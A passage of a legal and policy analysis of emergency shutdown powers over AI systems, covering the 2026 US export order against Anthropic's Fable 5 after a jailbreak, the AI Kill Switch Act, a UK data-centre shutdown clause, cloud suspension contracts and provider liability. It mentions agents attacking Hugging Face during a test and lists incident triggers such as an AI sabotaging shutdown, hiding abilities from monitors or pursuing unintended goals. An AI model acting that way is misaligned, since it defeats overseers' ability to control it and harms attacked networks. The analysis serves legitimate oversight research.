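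The order applied only to foreigners, wherever they were. Under the "deemed export" rule, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. Anthropic therefore had to shut out Canadians in Chicago as well as Toronto, and its own foreign employees, unless they were permanent residents. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company suspended access for everyone because the order took effect at once and it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Its older models stayed available.

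A company that already knew its customers' nationalities might have kept serving Americans. This is a practical argument for the identity checks that the Department of Commerce proposed for cloud companies in 2024, although those checks would identify the account holder, not every employee who uses the account.

The two sides still disagree about how dangerous the jailbreak was. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said it made a cyberweapon operable. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described it as a narrow technique that had turned up a few minor, previously known flaws. Anthropic later reported that several weaker models, including some from rival companies, could find the same flaws. In one case Fable had also written code to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tested could do the same.

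Anthropic ran those tests on its own product, but some outsiders agreed with the company. Katie Moussouris, a security executive to whom Anthropic showed Amazon's findings, told Axios that the response "seems way out of line with what's actually in the research report". The Miami Herald reported that more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter supporting Anthropic's position. The government has not published the evidence behind its assessment, so the public record favours Anthropic on this point.

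The jailbreak may not have been the only reason for the order. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable came out. Anthropic had upset officials by adding about 50 organisations to the officials' approved list of Mythos users. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the bureau in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" (S&P Global, 2026).

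As Anthropic's investor, supplier and reseller, Amazon had much to lose by cutting the company off itself. A provider that calls the government instead leaves that decision to the government. Herrera and Nolan found it unclear whether Jassy expected his call to lead to export controls, and Amazon declined to discuss what it had told officials. A provider with a competing product could make the same call for worse reasons, and the developer might never learn exactly what the provider had said.

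### Export law as an off switch

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. It takes effect immediately and requires no public consultation. The Department of Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly to stop American firms from supplying chips or chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026). The letter to Anthropic was far broader, because it covered every foreigner in the world.

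Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation about exports that might reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. The second does not easily explain why the order also shut out people in Canada and the United Kingdom.

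More basically, using a model may not be an export at all. A customer sends a question over the internet and receives an answer, but never receives the model's weights. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, the export bureau advised companies that using software remotely was not an export. The House has since passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give the bureau power over remote use. This suggests that many legislators thought the bureau didn't already have that power.

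Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* compares using an AI model to receiving a program's object code, the version that computers run. Export rules treat giving a foreigner in the United States a program's source code, the version that programmers write, as a deemed export. They exclude object code, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the source from it. By the same reasoning, ordinary use of a model should not be a controlled export, even if the government argues that foreigners can copy the model's abilities by asking it huge numbers of questions and training another model on the answers.

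Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, was more sympathetic to the government and called the legal authority plausible. Export law covers information needed to develop or use controlled items, which could include answers that help someone build a cyberweapon. However, he wrote before the letter became public. The letter controlled the models themselves rather than particular kinds of answer, which weakens this defence.

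No court has settled the matter. Legion LegalTech, a Fable user with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June but dropped the case after access returned, as Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) notes. The Export Control Reform Act exempts decisions made under it from the general federal statute on judicial review, so future challengers would have to argue that officials violated the Constitution or exceeded their powers altogether.

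Even if the courts upheld it, an export order would often fail to stop a dangerous AI system, because it only restricts who may use the model. Anthropic could have kept Fable running for American staff throughout the ban. If the software firm in the running example were American and employed only Americans, an export order against the developer of its model would not stop the firm's agent from breaking into networks.

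The letter also affected cloud companies that had not received it. Amazon, Google and Microsoft offered Fable through their own services, and Anthropic had to restore access there separately. Mayer Brown warns that the same reasoning could apply to any company that sells AI products through the cloud.

Export law was more effective for bargaining. In return for the lifting of controls on its models, Anthropic promised to look for security risks, report malicious activity, work with the government on standards for new releases and give officials early access to its most capable models. It also trained a new filter that blocks more than 99% of attempts to use the technique Amazon found, but stops more harmless requests too. In his letter of 30 June, Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its promises. As Spencer Fane points out, the letter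 set no criteria for doing so and promised no notice, hearing or appeal.

Ten days before the directive, President Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary scheme for testing models before release and disclaimed any mandatory licensing. Kessler told the committee that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they stay outside that scheme. Companies that watched Anthropic lose its newest products for 18 days will probably feel they have to join.

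### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a bill on 23 July 2026 that would create a dedicated emergency power. They cite the attack on Hugging Face and complain that the Commerce Department had to "awkwardly use an export law" against Anthropic (Rep. Ted Lieu's office, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026).

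The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would apply to a company only if it meets all three of these conditions:

- it operates a large AI system, or a product that contains one
- it offers that system to others through a hosted service or a programming interface
- together with its affiliates, it earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous calendar year.

A system counts as large if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at market prices.

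The Secretary of Homeland Security would act through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the federal agency that defends civilian networks. CISA would have to make rules requiring each covered company to be able to stop a model from answering, cut off users' access, suspend a particular account and shut the system down completely. It would have to consider graduated responses to credible risks, such as slowing the model, limiting its computing power, disabling one of its abilities, or moving services that depend on it to a backup or an earlier version. It would also have to consider whether a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure.

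Companies would have 15 days to report a "covered incident", which could take any of four forms:

- someone or something sabotages a lawful instruction to shut the system down
- the system does something unintended that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage
- the system hides an ability, intention or action from the tools that monitor it or shut it down
- the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

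The Secretary could issue an emergency order only after determining, in consultation with the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, that one of these incidents "has occurred". But three of the four triggers require no harm, so the Secretary could issue one before anyone was hurt. For example, an agent changing one of its own safety settings without permission would qualify. The main protection against overreaction is that the order must be proportionate to the incident.

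The bill is a poorer fit for the two events that inspired it than its sponsors suggest. It excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI was running a test when its agents attacked Hugging Face. Red-teaming has to take place in a controlled environment, so officials could argue that the exclusion ended when the agents reached the internet. OpenAI could reply that the bill leaves "other structured testing" undefined.

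The Fable jailbreak probably would not have qualified either, because nobody had reported any damage and the model was doing what a user had asked. A government that wanted to withdraw a model because someone might misuse it would still need another legal power, perhaps export law again.

A firm that only rents out servers appears to fall outside the bill, because it does not operate the model. A cloud company that sells access to hosted models might meet all three conditions. Amazon, Google and Microsoft resell so much of Anthropic's output that at least one may well earn more than $500 million a year from Claude. But the bill requires a covered entity to be able to stop technology "of such covered entity", and Amazon could argue that Claude belongs to Anthropic.

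CISA might be able to extend the law to compute providers later, because it would have to update the definition of a covered company by rule within 90 days and every year after that. Such a change would probably lead to a lawsuit over how far an agency may broaden a definition that Congress wrote.

If the software firm's agent uses a large commercial model, the Secretary could order the developer to suspend the firm's account. But if the firm downloaded an open model and runs it on rented machines, the Secretary could not order anyone to stop the agent. The software firm is too small for the bill to cover, and the bill does not cover its cloud company, which could stop the agent but does not operate the model.

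A company that receives an order must carry it out, preserve the model's weights and activity records, notify users as far as practicable and confirm that it has complied. It has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but must obey in the meantime. The Secretary then has five days to answer, and silence counts as a refusal. The company can also petition the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order, but the bill sets no deadline for the court to rule.

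Fines could reach $2 million a day for breaking the ordinary duties and $20 million a day for violations connected with an emergency order. A company that only just meets the revenue test earns about $1.4 million a day from its model, so the fine for defying an order could be nearly fifteen times its daily revenue from the model. The largest developers might be able to bear $20 million a day for a short time, but CISA could also ask the Attorney General to seek a court order.

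Congress has not passed the bill, which will lapse with the other unfinished bills in January 2027 unless both chambers act first.

### The British shutdown clause

In the United Kingdom, the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, a government bill that updates the country's network security rules. The amendment would create a power that applies directly to data centres. Eleven other MPs from several parties signed it, and the campaign group ControlAI backed it. The government did not endorse it, according to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose 'kill switch' to shut down rogue AI systems*.

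The UK Parliament's *"Last-resort" powers in respect of data centres and AI models* (2026) would allow regulations letting the Secretary of State order the shutdown of a data centre or an AI system in it. The minister would need reasonable grounds to believe that AI had caused or contributed to a breach or failure of important computer systems, and that this posed a catastrophic risk. The clause defines this as a reasonable likelihood of large-scale disruption to essential services, serious damage to national security or severe, large-scale harm to human life. The clause covers both criminals who use AI and systems that escape control, so officials could act without first working out which they were facing.

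Data centre operators would have to install the necessary equipment, provide a secure channel for the minister's orders and hold regular emergency exercises. The exercises are a sensible requirement because they could reveal faults like the one that disabled OpenAI's automatic stop in September 2026. After a shutdown, the operator would have to report on the incident and take steps to prevent a repeat before reopening. The clause sets no time limit for this, so a data centre could stay closed long after the danger had passed.

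The clause would cover colocation operators, which California's SB 1047 probably would not have covered. But these operators could stop a single AI system only by cutting off the tenant's whole rack.

The definitions left a gap, because an AI system counted only if it was available to a substantial number of people in the country or to providers of essential services. A private agent on leased racks, like the one in Colgan and colleagues' scenario, might not have counted even if it was attacking hospitals. A model still in training would not have counted either, although Andrea Miotti, who runs ControlAI, argued that the power would help if someone was developing superintelligent AI in Britain.

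The clause requires written notice of "the action taken" as soon as reasonably practicable, which may be after the machines are off. Computer Weekly overstated this when it reported that operators would get as much notice as possible before a shutdown. Operators would get the written notice, and the right to apply to the High Court, only when officials use separate enforcement powers to close premises or turn systems off themselves. Officials could use those powers if they reasonably believed that an operator had broken, or was about to break, the rules on equipment, channels or drills.

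The High Court could confirm, change or cancel the requirements and award compensation. This route to compensation, the clearest in the clause, would be open to operators that officials suspected of an offence. An operator that obeyed the minister at once could not use it and would have to seek ordinary judicial review.

Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) records that the Commons debated the clause, along with many others, on 16 June 2026. In the debate, the chair of the science and technology committee cited the withdrawal of Fable four days earlier as a reason to worry about relying on American technology. A British minister's power over data centres in Britain would not stop an American official from switching off a service that British hospitals use.

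The bill went to the House of Lords without Sobel's clause. Lord Clement-Jones and Baroness Kidron then proposed a revised version of it, which appears in the UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026) of 21 August. Their version extends the duties to companies that deploy AI on a large scale and sets a maximum prison sentence of two years for neglecting them. It also covers any AI system operating from a data centre, which closes much of the gap for private agents.

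The revision contains a drafting error. It adds a subsection on penalties but does not renumber the cross-references after it, so the duty to notify operators now refers to the penalties instead of the enforcement powers. A court could probably work out what Parliament meant, but operators should not have to go to court to find out whether they have a right to be heard.

Peers do not vote in Grand Committee, so one objection can block an amendment there. Supporters can try again at a later stage, but the clause is unlikely to pass without the government's backing.

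### What governments could use now

A government's quickest tool is a request. Some weeks before the directive, the US government asked Anthropic to cut off a foreign telecommunications company's access to Mythos, and a source close to Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that it did so quickly. But Anthropic refused to withdraw Fable itself voluntarily. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted such requests. A cloud company would probably react the same way. It might gladly suspend one small customer after a call from the FBI, but it would want a written order before cutting off its largest one.

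Sanctions can stop a provider from serving a foreign customer. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets the President block dealings with foreigners after declaring an emergency over a threat from abroad, and a 2015 order lets the Treasury use this power against foreign hackers. Existing sanctions on Russia also cover some cloud services. But the Act exempts "informational materials", a category that might include a model's answers, and the Act would not help against an American customer. The Harvard Law Review essay concludes that a 2019 executive order on technology from foreign adversaries is also a poor fit, because it concerns imports.

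A court order is probably the best existing tool against an American customer. A federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order without hearing the other side if waiting would cause irreparable harm. The order lasts up to 14 days unless the judge extends it. In 2011 Microsoft persuaded a federal court to let it seize servers that controlled Rustock, a network of hijacked computers that sent spam. Microsoft's staff and US marshals then took the equipment from hosting companies in several American cities.

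The Rustock case shows that a court can act against machines at a hosting company even when nobody knows who is renting them. But investigators spent months preparing that case, and an AI agent could move to other machines within hours. A judge would also want evidence linking the agent to particular machines. The provider could speed up the process by preserving its records and telling the court that it does not object.

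Other American powers are less suitable. CISA can issue emergency directives, but they bind federal agencies, not private companies. The Communications Act of 1934 lets the President close communications facilities during a war or the threat of one. It is uncertain how far this applies to a modern data centre, and a runaway agent may have nothing to do with a war. Officials also lack a quick and clearly lawful way to cut off a data centre's electricity.

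British ministers can control exports under the Export Control Act 2002, but according to an article on Mondaq, this power would not directly stop a British company from using British technology. A minister told the committee examining the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that Part 4 would let the Secretary of State issue national security directions (Parallel Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Third sitting) Debate* (2026)). Such a direction might be enough to make a data centre disconnect a system, but Part 4 does not set out the drills and shutdown equipment that Sobel wanted.

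The Civil Contingencies Act 2004 gives ministers broader powers. In an emergency that threatens serious damage to human welfare, they can make temporary regulations that do almost anything an Act of Parliament could. Ministers could probably use these regulations to order a data centre to shut down. The regulations expire after 30 days, or after seven if Parliament does not approve them. Ministers may use the Act only when existing law would be too slow or too weak, and they did not use it even in the Covid-19 pandemic.

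### Protection for those who receive an order

A government has to issue an emergency order before a full hearing, or the order will come too late. It can still give reasons, limit what it orders and allow an independent review soon afterwards. The June directive provided little of this protection, and the two proposals would provide more.

| | June 2026 directive | AI Kill Switch Act | UK clause, Lords version |
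|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Secretary of Commerce | Secretary of Homeland Security, after consulting two other officials | Secretary of State |
| Reasons | No details of the security concern in the letter | Report to Congress, with no deadline | Report to Parliament within seven days, then a debate |
| First review | None; Anthropic negotiated | Same Secretary, within about a week | None for the shutdown order itself |
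| Court | Ordinary lawsuit, with limits on review | Federal appeals court | High Court after enforcement action; otherwise ordinary judicial review |
| Penalty | Criminal and civil penalties | Up to $20 million a day | Up to two years in prison for neglecting required preparations |

Critics of the directive feared that the government was punishing a company it disliked. Earlier in 2026 the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let it use its models for autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth welcomed the export order as proof that breaking with Anthropic had been right. An official, however, told Axios that other models did not reach the level of Mythos. OpenAI also came under pressure and limited the first release of its next model to approved customers at the government's request. But only Anthropic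 received an order, and the government has published no standard for checking whether that order was justified.

Lieu replies that the government needs "clear authority and process". His bill would make abuse harder by listing what can trigger an order and requiring a report to Congress. But the first appeal would go to the official who gave the order, who has little reason to admit a mistake. An independent judge who could review secret evidence within a day or two would be a better check, and the review would not have to delay the order.

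Critics also say the government acted too hastily in June. It did not put the order through an interagency review, and Kessler said none was required. If Anthropic's tests are right, a few more hours of checking would have shown that ordinary models could do the same thing. The government's defenders blame Anthropic for refusing to pause Fable while the two sides investigated, and a temporary pause would have avoided much of the trouble. The Kill Switch Act's duty to consult two other officials might catch an obvious error, but it sets no minimum standard of evidence.

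Some opponents think the switch itself is dangerous (Washington Examiner, *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it*, 2026). A hostile state could try to hijack any channel that lets an official shut down a data centre. The British clause at least requires the channel to be secure, while the American bill leaves such details to CISA.

A mandatory switch could also make people think a system is safer than it is. A company might pass every test of its switch and still be unable to stop copies of the system running on someone else's machines. An opinion piece in CyberScoop warns that fixing runaway agents "won't be that simple". Connor Leahy of ControlAI supports the bill and calls it a step in the right direction, but agrees that more work is needed.

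Another supporter, Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, argues that "brakes are the reason cars go fast" and predicts that companies with reliable controls will enter higher-stakes markets. This is a good commercial argument for the bill, but it strengthens the worry about false confidence. If companies put AI into hospitals and power stations because it can be switched off, the switch has to work, and shutting the AI off there will do more damage.

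Anthropic does not object to the power in principle. It wrote in its statement on the directive that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". A developer could test its own model and dispute the facts in that process. A compute provider usually couldn't dispute them, because it doesn't see what its customer is running. The customer may have the evidence, but neither proposal gives a customer that only rents machines its own right to contest the order.

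## Who is liable if a provider cuts off the wrong customer, or fails to act?

In an emergency, a provider might mistakenly cut off a customer who has done nothing dangerous or leave a dangerous system running. At present, neither mistake is likely to cost an American cloud company much in court. Its standard contract protects it from the customer's claims, and judges seldom make a company pay strangers for harm that its customers cause.

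### What the standard contracts allow

Suppose the cloud company misreads the time zone in a complaint about the software firm's agent. A bakery now has the IP address the agent used, so the company mistakenly shuts down the bakery's online shop on the busiest weekend of the year. The bakery's rights depend mainly on the terms it accepted when it opened its account.

Amazon's cloud division, AWS, may suspend a customer immediately under its customer agreement, last updated in June 2026, if it reasonably determines that the customer's use poses a security risk to its services or "any third party". AWS must notify the customer, but an emailed notice takes effect when AWS sends it, even if nobody reads it. Microsoft's online agreement, which dates from March 2019 and was still on its website in September 2026, requires notice before a suspension unless Microsoft reasonably believes that it has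 to act at once. Google Cloud normally gives a customer 24 hours to correct a breach of its acceptable use policy, which lists prohibited uses, but it can act immediately to protect its services or other customers.

| | AWS | Microsoft | Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main ground for immediate suspension | Reasonable finding of a security risk to anyone | Breach of the rules, if Microsoft reasonably believes it cannot wait | Reasonable belief that its services or customers need protection; breach of use restrictions |
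| Extent | Any or all services | The minimum necessary part | Any or all services |
| When it ends | Not stated | When the need ends | When the problem is resolved |
| Cap on damages | 12 months' fees for the services concerned | The same | The same |
| Losses excluded | Lost profits, unavailability of services | Lost profits, business interruption | Lost profits and revenue |
| If a victim sues the provider | Customer covers the provider's losses | Customer defends the provider if the claim arises from misuse | Customer covers the provider's losses if the claim arises from its applications or misuse |

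Whether cutting off the bakery breached its contract depends on the wording. AWS needs only a reasonable belief to suspend a customer, so an honest mistake might not be a breach, although misreading a time zone probably isn't reasonable. Microsoft may suspend a customer for misuse only if the customer has actually broken the rules, so even a careful mistake would probably be a breach.

Google's terms let it act immediately to protect certain parties, but a hospital that doesn't use Google Cloud is not among them. Google may also suspend a customer at once for breaking its use restrictions, which incorporate the acceptable use policy, so it could probably skip the 24 hours if a customer's agent were attacking the hospital. In October 2026 Google extended these restrictions to cover AI agents explicitly, according to ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to companies' terms.

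Even if the bakery proved a breach, it would recover little money. If it pays $200 a month, each contract caps its claim at $2,400, and all three exclude lost profits, which make up most of its loss. AWS also excludes liability for the unavailability of its services, so the bakery might get nothing. In the United States it would have to use a small claims court or private arbitration, and it could not join other customers in a class action.

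These limits have exceptions. For customers in the European Union, AWS accepts full liability for gross negligence and wilful misconduct. Many American states also will not enforce clauses that excuse a company from liability for deliberate or extremely careless conduct. A provider would run a greater risk of liability by ignoring clear proof of the bakery's innocence than by misreading a time zone.

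The contracts also help a provider that acts too late. If companies hacked by the agent sued AWS, the software firm would have to pay for AWS's defence and cover its losses. If the firm couldn't pay in full, AWS would have to bear the rest.

AWS may also close an account immediately to comply with "requests of governmental entities". A call from an official could therefore be enough to allow a cut-off under the contract, even if the official had no legal power to order one.

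Large customers often have better protection. Google's online terms do not apply to a customer that has signed a separate agreement for the same services, and a developer that spends billions of dollars on computing can negotiate notice periods and remedies that a small business would not get. Providers therefore face the greatest legal risk from the customers most likely to have highly capable systems.

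### *Parler v. Amazon Web Services*

Amazon Web Services (AWS) relied on its suspension clause to cut off Parler after the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. Parler, a social network with about 15 million accounts, did little to moderate its users' posts. It said it had a backlog of 26,000 posts that might have encouraged violence. On 9 January AWS told Parler that it would suspend its account just before midnight on 10 January. Parler went offline that night and sued the next morning.

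Parler asked the court to make AWS restore its service while the case went on. Judge Barbara Rothstein refused in the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Order Denying Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2021). Parler argued that its contract gave it 30 days to correct a breach, but the judge pointed to the next clause, which let AWS suspend or terminate the account immediately if Parler was in breach. Parler had not denied that some posts broke the rules.

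Parler's other two claims were no more successful. It alleged that AWS had conspired with Twitter to restrain competition, but it had no evidence of an agreement, and AWS did not yet host Twitter's main service. It also accused AWS of wrongfully interfering with its business, but the judge said that a company does not interfere improperly when it exercises its legal rights in good faith.

Parler said the suspension threatened it with "extinction". The judge accepted that such an injury might be irreparable, but noted that Parler had admitted money could make up for much of it. Legal IT Insider's *Judge denies Parler's request for reinstatement by Amazon Web Services* reports that she also rejected the idea that the public interest favoured making AWS host violent content. Parler came back online with another host about five weeks later. It dropped the federal case and sued again in a state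 court, so the order never became a final ruling on the contract.

The decision helps providers, but Parler was an unusually weak plaintiff. It conceded the breach, and AWS said it had been complaining about the posts for weeks. A customer whose agent has just started attacking strangers may deny any breach, and the provider may have only an hour of traffic records. A provider that competes with its customer would also have more trouble showing good faith than AWS did.

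AWS has since made its terms slightly more favorable to customers. In 2021, it could terminate an account immediately whenever it had the right to suspend it. It must now wait until the problem has gone uncorrected for 30 days after the suspension, unless the problem cannot be corrected or another ground for immediate termination applies. AWS can still suspend an account immediately, so the change would not slow an emergency response, but a customer is now less likely to lose its account permanently because of a false alarm.

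### Elon Musk's claim to Anthropic's chips

When Anthropic rented the Colossus 1 data centre from SpaceX in May 2026, Musk wrote on X that SpaceX had the right to take the computing power back if Anthropic's AI "engages in actions that harm humanity" (quoted in Willison, 2026, *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal*). Willison assumed that Musk himself would decide what counts as harm, and called this a new supply risk for Anthropic.

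It isn't clear that SpaceX has this right. The companies' press release did not mention it, and Roytburg (2026), in *Elon Musk called Anthropic ‘evil’ 3 months ago*, could not establish whether the contract included it. A post by one party does not normally change a signed agreement. SpaceX's stock-market filing, which Willison (2026) quotes, confirms the 90-day notice period.

Musk later described the arrangement differently, as a 180-day lease that either side could then cancel on 90 days' notice. According to The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease*, he promised Anthropic a "reasonable off-ramp" but said SpaceX might need the capacity back if computing power became very scarce. SpaceX's filing does not mention the 180-day period and describes payments of $1.25 billion a month until May 2029.

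SpaceX can end the deal on 90 days' notice without any finding of harm. The right that Musk claimed would matter only if SpaceX wanted to stop Anthropic's systems sooner. If the contract contains no such right, an immediate cut-off would probably be a breach. Anthropic would lose computing power that rents for about $3.75 billion over the notice period. Its claim would depend on the cost of replacing that capacity and on any limits in the contract, which the companies have not published.

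Even a written right to act on "harm to humanity" would work poorly in an emergency. Under AWS's standard clause, an arbitrator can examine whether AWS reasonably found a security risk. But nobody has defined "harm to humanity" for a model that helps millions of people and assists a few criminals. SpaceX also has a rival model, so outsiders could not easily tell whether it had acted for safety or business reasons.

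### Why victims would struggle to sue

Now suppose the cloud company correctly identifies the software firm's agent but does nothing for two days, while the agent breaks into a hospital. The hospital has no contract with the cloud company, so its most likely claim is negligence. It must show that the company owed it a duty of care, breached that duty by being less careful than a reasonable company would have been, and caused the harm by doing so.

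Duty is the hardest of these to prove. American courts generally do not require one person to protect a stranger from another, but they make exceptions for some special relationships. For example, a hotel must take reasonable care to protect its guests, and in *Tarasoff v. Regents* (1976) California's highest court held that psychotherapists may have to protect a person threatened by a patient. A cloud company controls its machines more closely than a therapist controls a patient, but it deals with its customers at arm's length and knows little about most of them.

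The hospital could argue instead that the company did more than stand by, because it kept supplying the machines after it learned how the customer was using them. Courts accept similar reasoning when someone lends a car to a driver who is obviously drunk. The argument is much stronger if the company had received a specific complaint that matched its own records. But courts are reluctant to award negligence damages to strangers for purely financial losses, so an injured patient would have a better claim than a business whose only loss was the cost of a clean-up.

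The US Supreme Court took a narrow view of a related kind of liability in *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023). An Islamic State gunman killed 39 people in an Istanbul nightclub in 2017, and relatives of one victim sued Twitter, Google and Facebook under an anti-terrorism law for letting the group use their services. The Court unanimously held that the companies had not aided the attack merely by offering the same services to everyone and failing to remove some users. The plaintiffs had also identified no duty to cut off customers after discovering that they were using a service for illegal ends, though the Court left open whether such a duty might exist in other circumstances.

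*Cox Communications v. Sony Music* (2026) was even closer to the cut-off question, because it concerned an internet provider that had not disconnected customers accused of copyright infringement. Record companies had sent Cox more than 163,000 notices of infringement. According to the law firm Harness IP (2026), they argued that Cox kept repeat offenders online for their subscription fees while disconnecting people who failed to pay. Cox did send warnings and suspend some accounts, according to the Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment*. A jury awarded the record companies $1 billion.

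An appeals court overturned the award but still held Cox liable for contributing to infringement, because it had kept serving customers it knew would infringe. The Supreme Court reversed that ruling on 25 March 2026. A provider is now liable for contributing to infringement only if it intends customers to use its service to infringe. Jones Day's *ISPs Off the Hook* (2026) explains that the plaintiff must show that the provider either encouraged infringement or designed the service for it; the cloud company in the example did neither.

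All nine justices agreed that Cox should win, but two did not accept the new test. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, wrote that the majority "unnecessarily limits secondary liability", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers*. Secondary liability is responsibility for helping with someone else's wrong.

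Neither case decides the hospital's claim, because one concerned an anti-terrorism law and the other copyright, while negligence is mostly a matter of state law. Lawyers will probably cite both anyway. Mann expects *Cox* to come up in disputes about "errant AI actors" that nobody intentionally designed to stray (*Justices reject billion-dollar judgment for copyright infringement by internet service provider*, 2026). When an agent has escaped its owner's control, there may be no intentional wrongdoer whom the provider could have helped. The hospital would then have to show that the provider itself was careless.

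If a court did recognise a duty, it might judge carelessness by a test that Judge Learned Hand proposed in 1947. Under it, a company is negligent if it failed to take a precaution that would have cost less than the harm multiplied by its probability. Isolating one virtual machine costs very little, so a provider that ignored a well-documented complaint for two days would struggle to defend itself.

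The hospital would still have to prove that an earlier cut-off would have prevented the break-in. An agent with accounts at other companies might have continued the attack from those accounts. Hugging Face, for example, would have struggled to show that a faster response from Modal would have prevented the attack on it, because the agents had other ways to reach the internet.

The hospital would probably sue the software firm and the model's developer first. Nikki Bhargava, a lawyer interviewed in TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs*, warns that causation is complicated in those suits too, because the model, the data and the company's supervision may all have contributed. She adds that some states will not let a developer or deployer escape liability by arguing that it did not control the model. But if the software firm cannot pay, the hospital has a strong reason to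 look for a richer defendant, such as the cloud company.

A legislature could create the missing duty. If a statute required providers to cut off an agent after a verified complaint, victims could use a violation as evidence of negligence, and in some states the violation would establish breach. The AI laws now in force in the United States put their main duties on developers, so the hospital would find little in them to cite against its attacker's cloud company.

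### When should a provider act?

An invented example shows how liability changes a provider's decision. Suppose a cut-off costs $20 million, counting everyone's losses. If the alarm is true, the cut-off has a 50% chance of preventing $1 billion of harm. If the alarm is false, the $20 million buys nothing. Let *p* be the probability that the alarm is true. Society gains from a cut-off if

*p* × 0.5 × $1 billion > $20 million,

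which means that *p* must be above 4%.

The provider makes a different calculation because it bears only part of each loss. Suppose it would bear 1% of the harm, through lawsuits or damage to its reputation, and half the cost of the cut-off. Even if the alarm were certainly true, acting would save the provider $5 million and cost it $10 million, so it would never act. If full legal immunity for the cut-off reduced the provider's own cost to zero, it would act on any suspicion.

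The general rule is that the provider acts when

*p* > 4% × (its share of the cut-off cost ÷ its share of the harm).

| Share of cut-off cost | Share of harm | Provider acts if the probability is above |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 4% |
| 50% | 1% | It never acts (the formula gives 200%) |
| 10% | 1% | 40% |
| 1% | 1% | 4% |
| 0% | 1% | 0% |
| 50% | 100% | 2% |

Both mistakes are expensive. If the probability is 10%, a provider that refuses to act saves $20 million but gives up an expected benefit of $50 million, a net loss to society of $30 million. If the probability is 1%, a provider with full immunity that cuts off the customer imposes $20 million in losses on others for an expected benefit of $5 million, a net loss of $15 million.

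The provider makes the right choice whenever its share of the customer's loss from a cutoff equals its share of the harm from failing to act, even if both shares are small. A law that only reduced liability for cutting customers off could therefore make matters worse if the provider already bears little of the customer's loss. Under the standard contracts, a small tenant such as the bakery can recover almost nothing. The provider's share of the harm is also close to zero, because it is hard for victims to sue. Its decision will then depend mostly on its reputation and the business it might lose.

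Even with legal immunity, a provider would still lose money by cutting off a customer. If the provider in the example had full immunity but expected to lose $100,000 in rent, it would act only if the probability was above 2%. For a customer like Anthropic, the lost rent could be thousands of times greater, so immunity might not change the provider's decision.

Choosing a milder measure may do more good than adjusting liability. If the provider could get the same result by isolating one machine at a cost of $20,000, society would gain from acting on any alarm with more than a 0.004% chance of being real. The original 4% threshold applies only to a drastic cut-off with no cheaper substitute. Nobody will know these probabilities precisely, but a provider can often improve its estimate by checking its traffic records for ten minutes.

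### Safe harbours in other fields

Congress has protected companies from similar dilemmas in copyright, banking and cybersecurity.

| | Copyright takedown | Bank reports | Cyber information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | Digital Millennium Copyright Act, 1998 | Bank Secrecy Act | Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act, 2015 |
| What the law protects | Removing material after a complaint | Reporting suspicious activity to the government | Monitoring systems and sharing signs of an attack |
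| Does it protect a cut-off? | Partly | No | No |
| Customer's remedy | Can demand the material back | None under the safe harbour; the bank may not reveal the report | None specific to the customer |

The copyright law comes closest to a rule for cut-offs. A company that hosts other people's material avoids damages for their infringement if it meets several conditions, including removing material promptly after a proper complaint and having a policy of closing repeat infringers' accounts. Google Cloud tells customers that it closes such accounts to keep this protection. The law also protects a host from the customer's claims if the host removes material in good faith. If the customer objects, the host must restore the material within 10 to 14 business days unless the complainant goes to court. Anyone who knowingly makes a false complaint may have to pay damages.

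An AI emergency rule could copy this procedure for restoring service, but the procedure would have to be much faster. A two-week wait is tolerable when the dispute is over a video, but it could ruin a bakery whose only shop is offline. The copyright system also encourages hosts to remove lawful material, since a host keeps its protection from liability if it acts on every complaint. *Cox* has probably reduced that incentive for internet providers, because a company that isn't liable has less need of a safe harbour.

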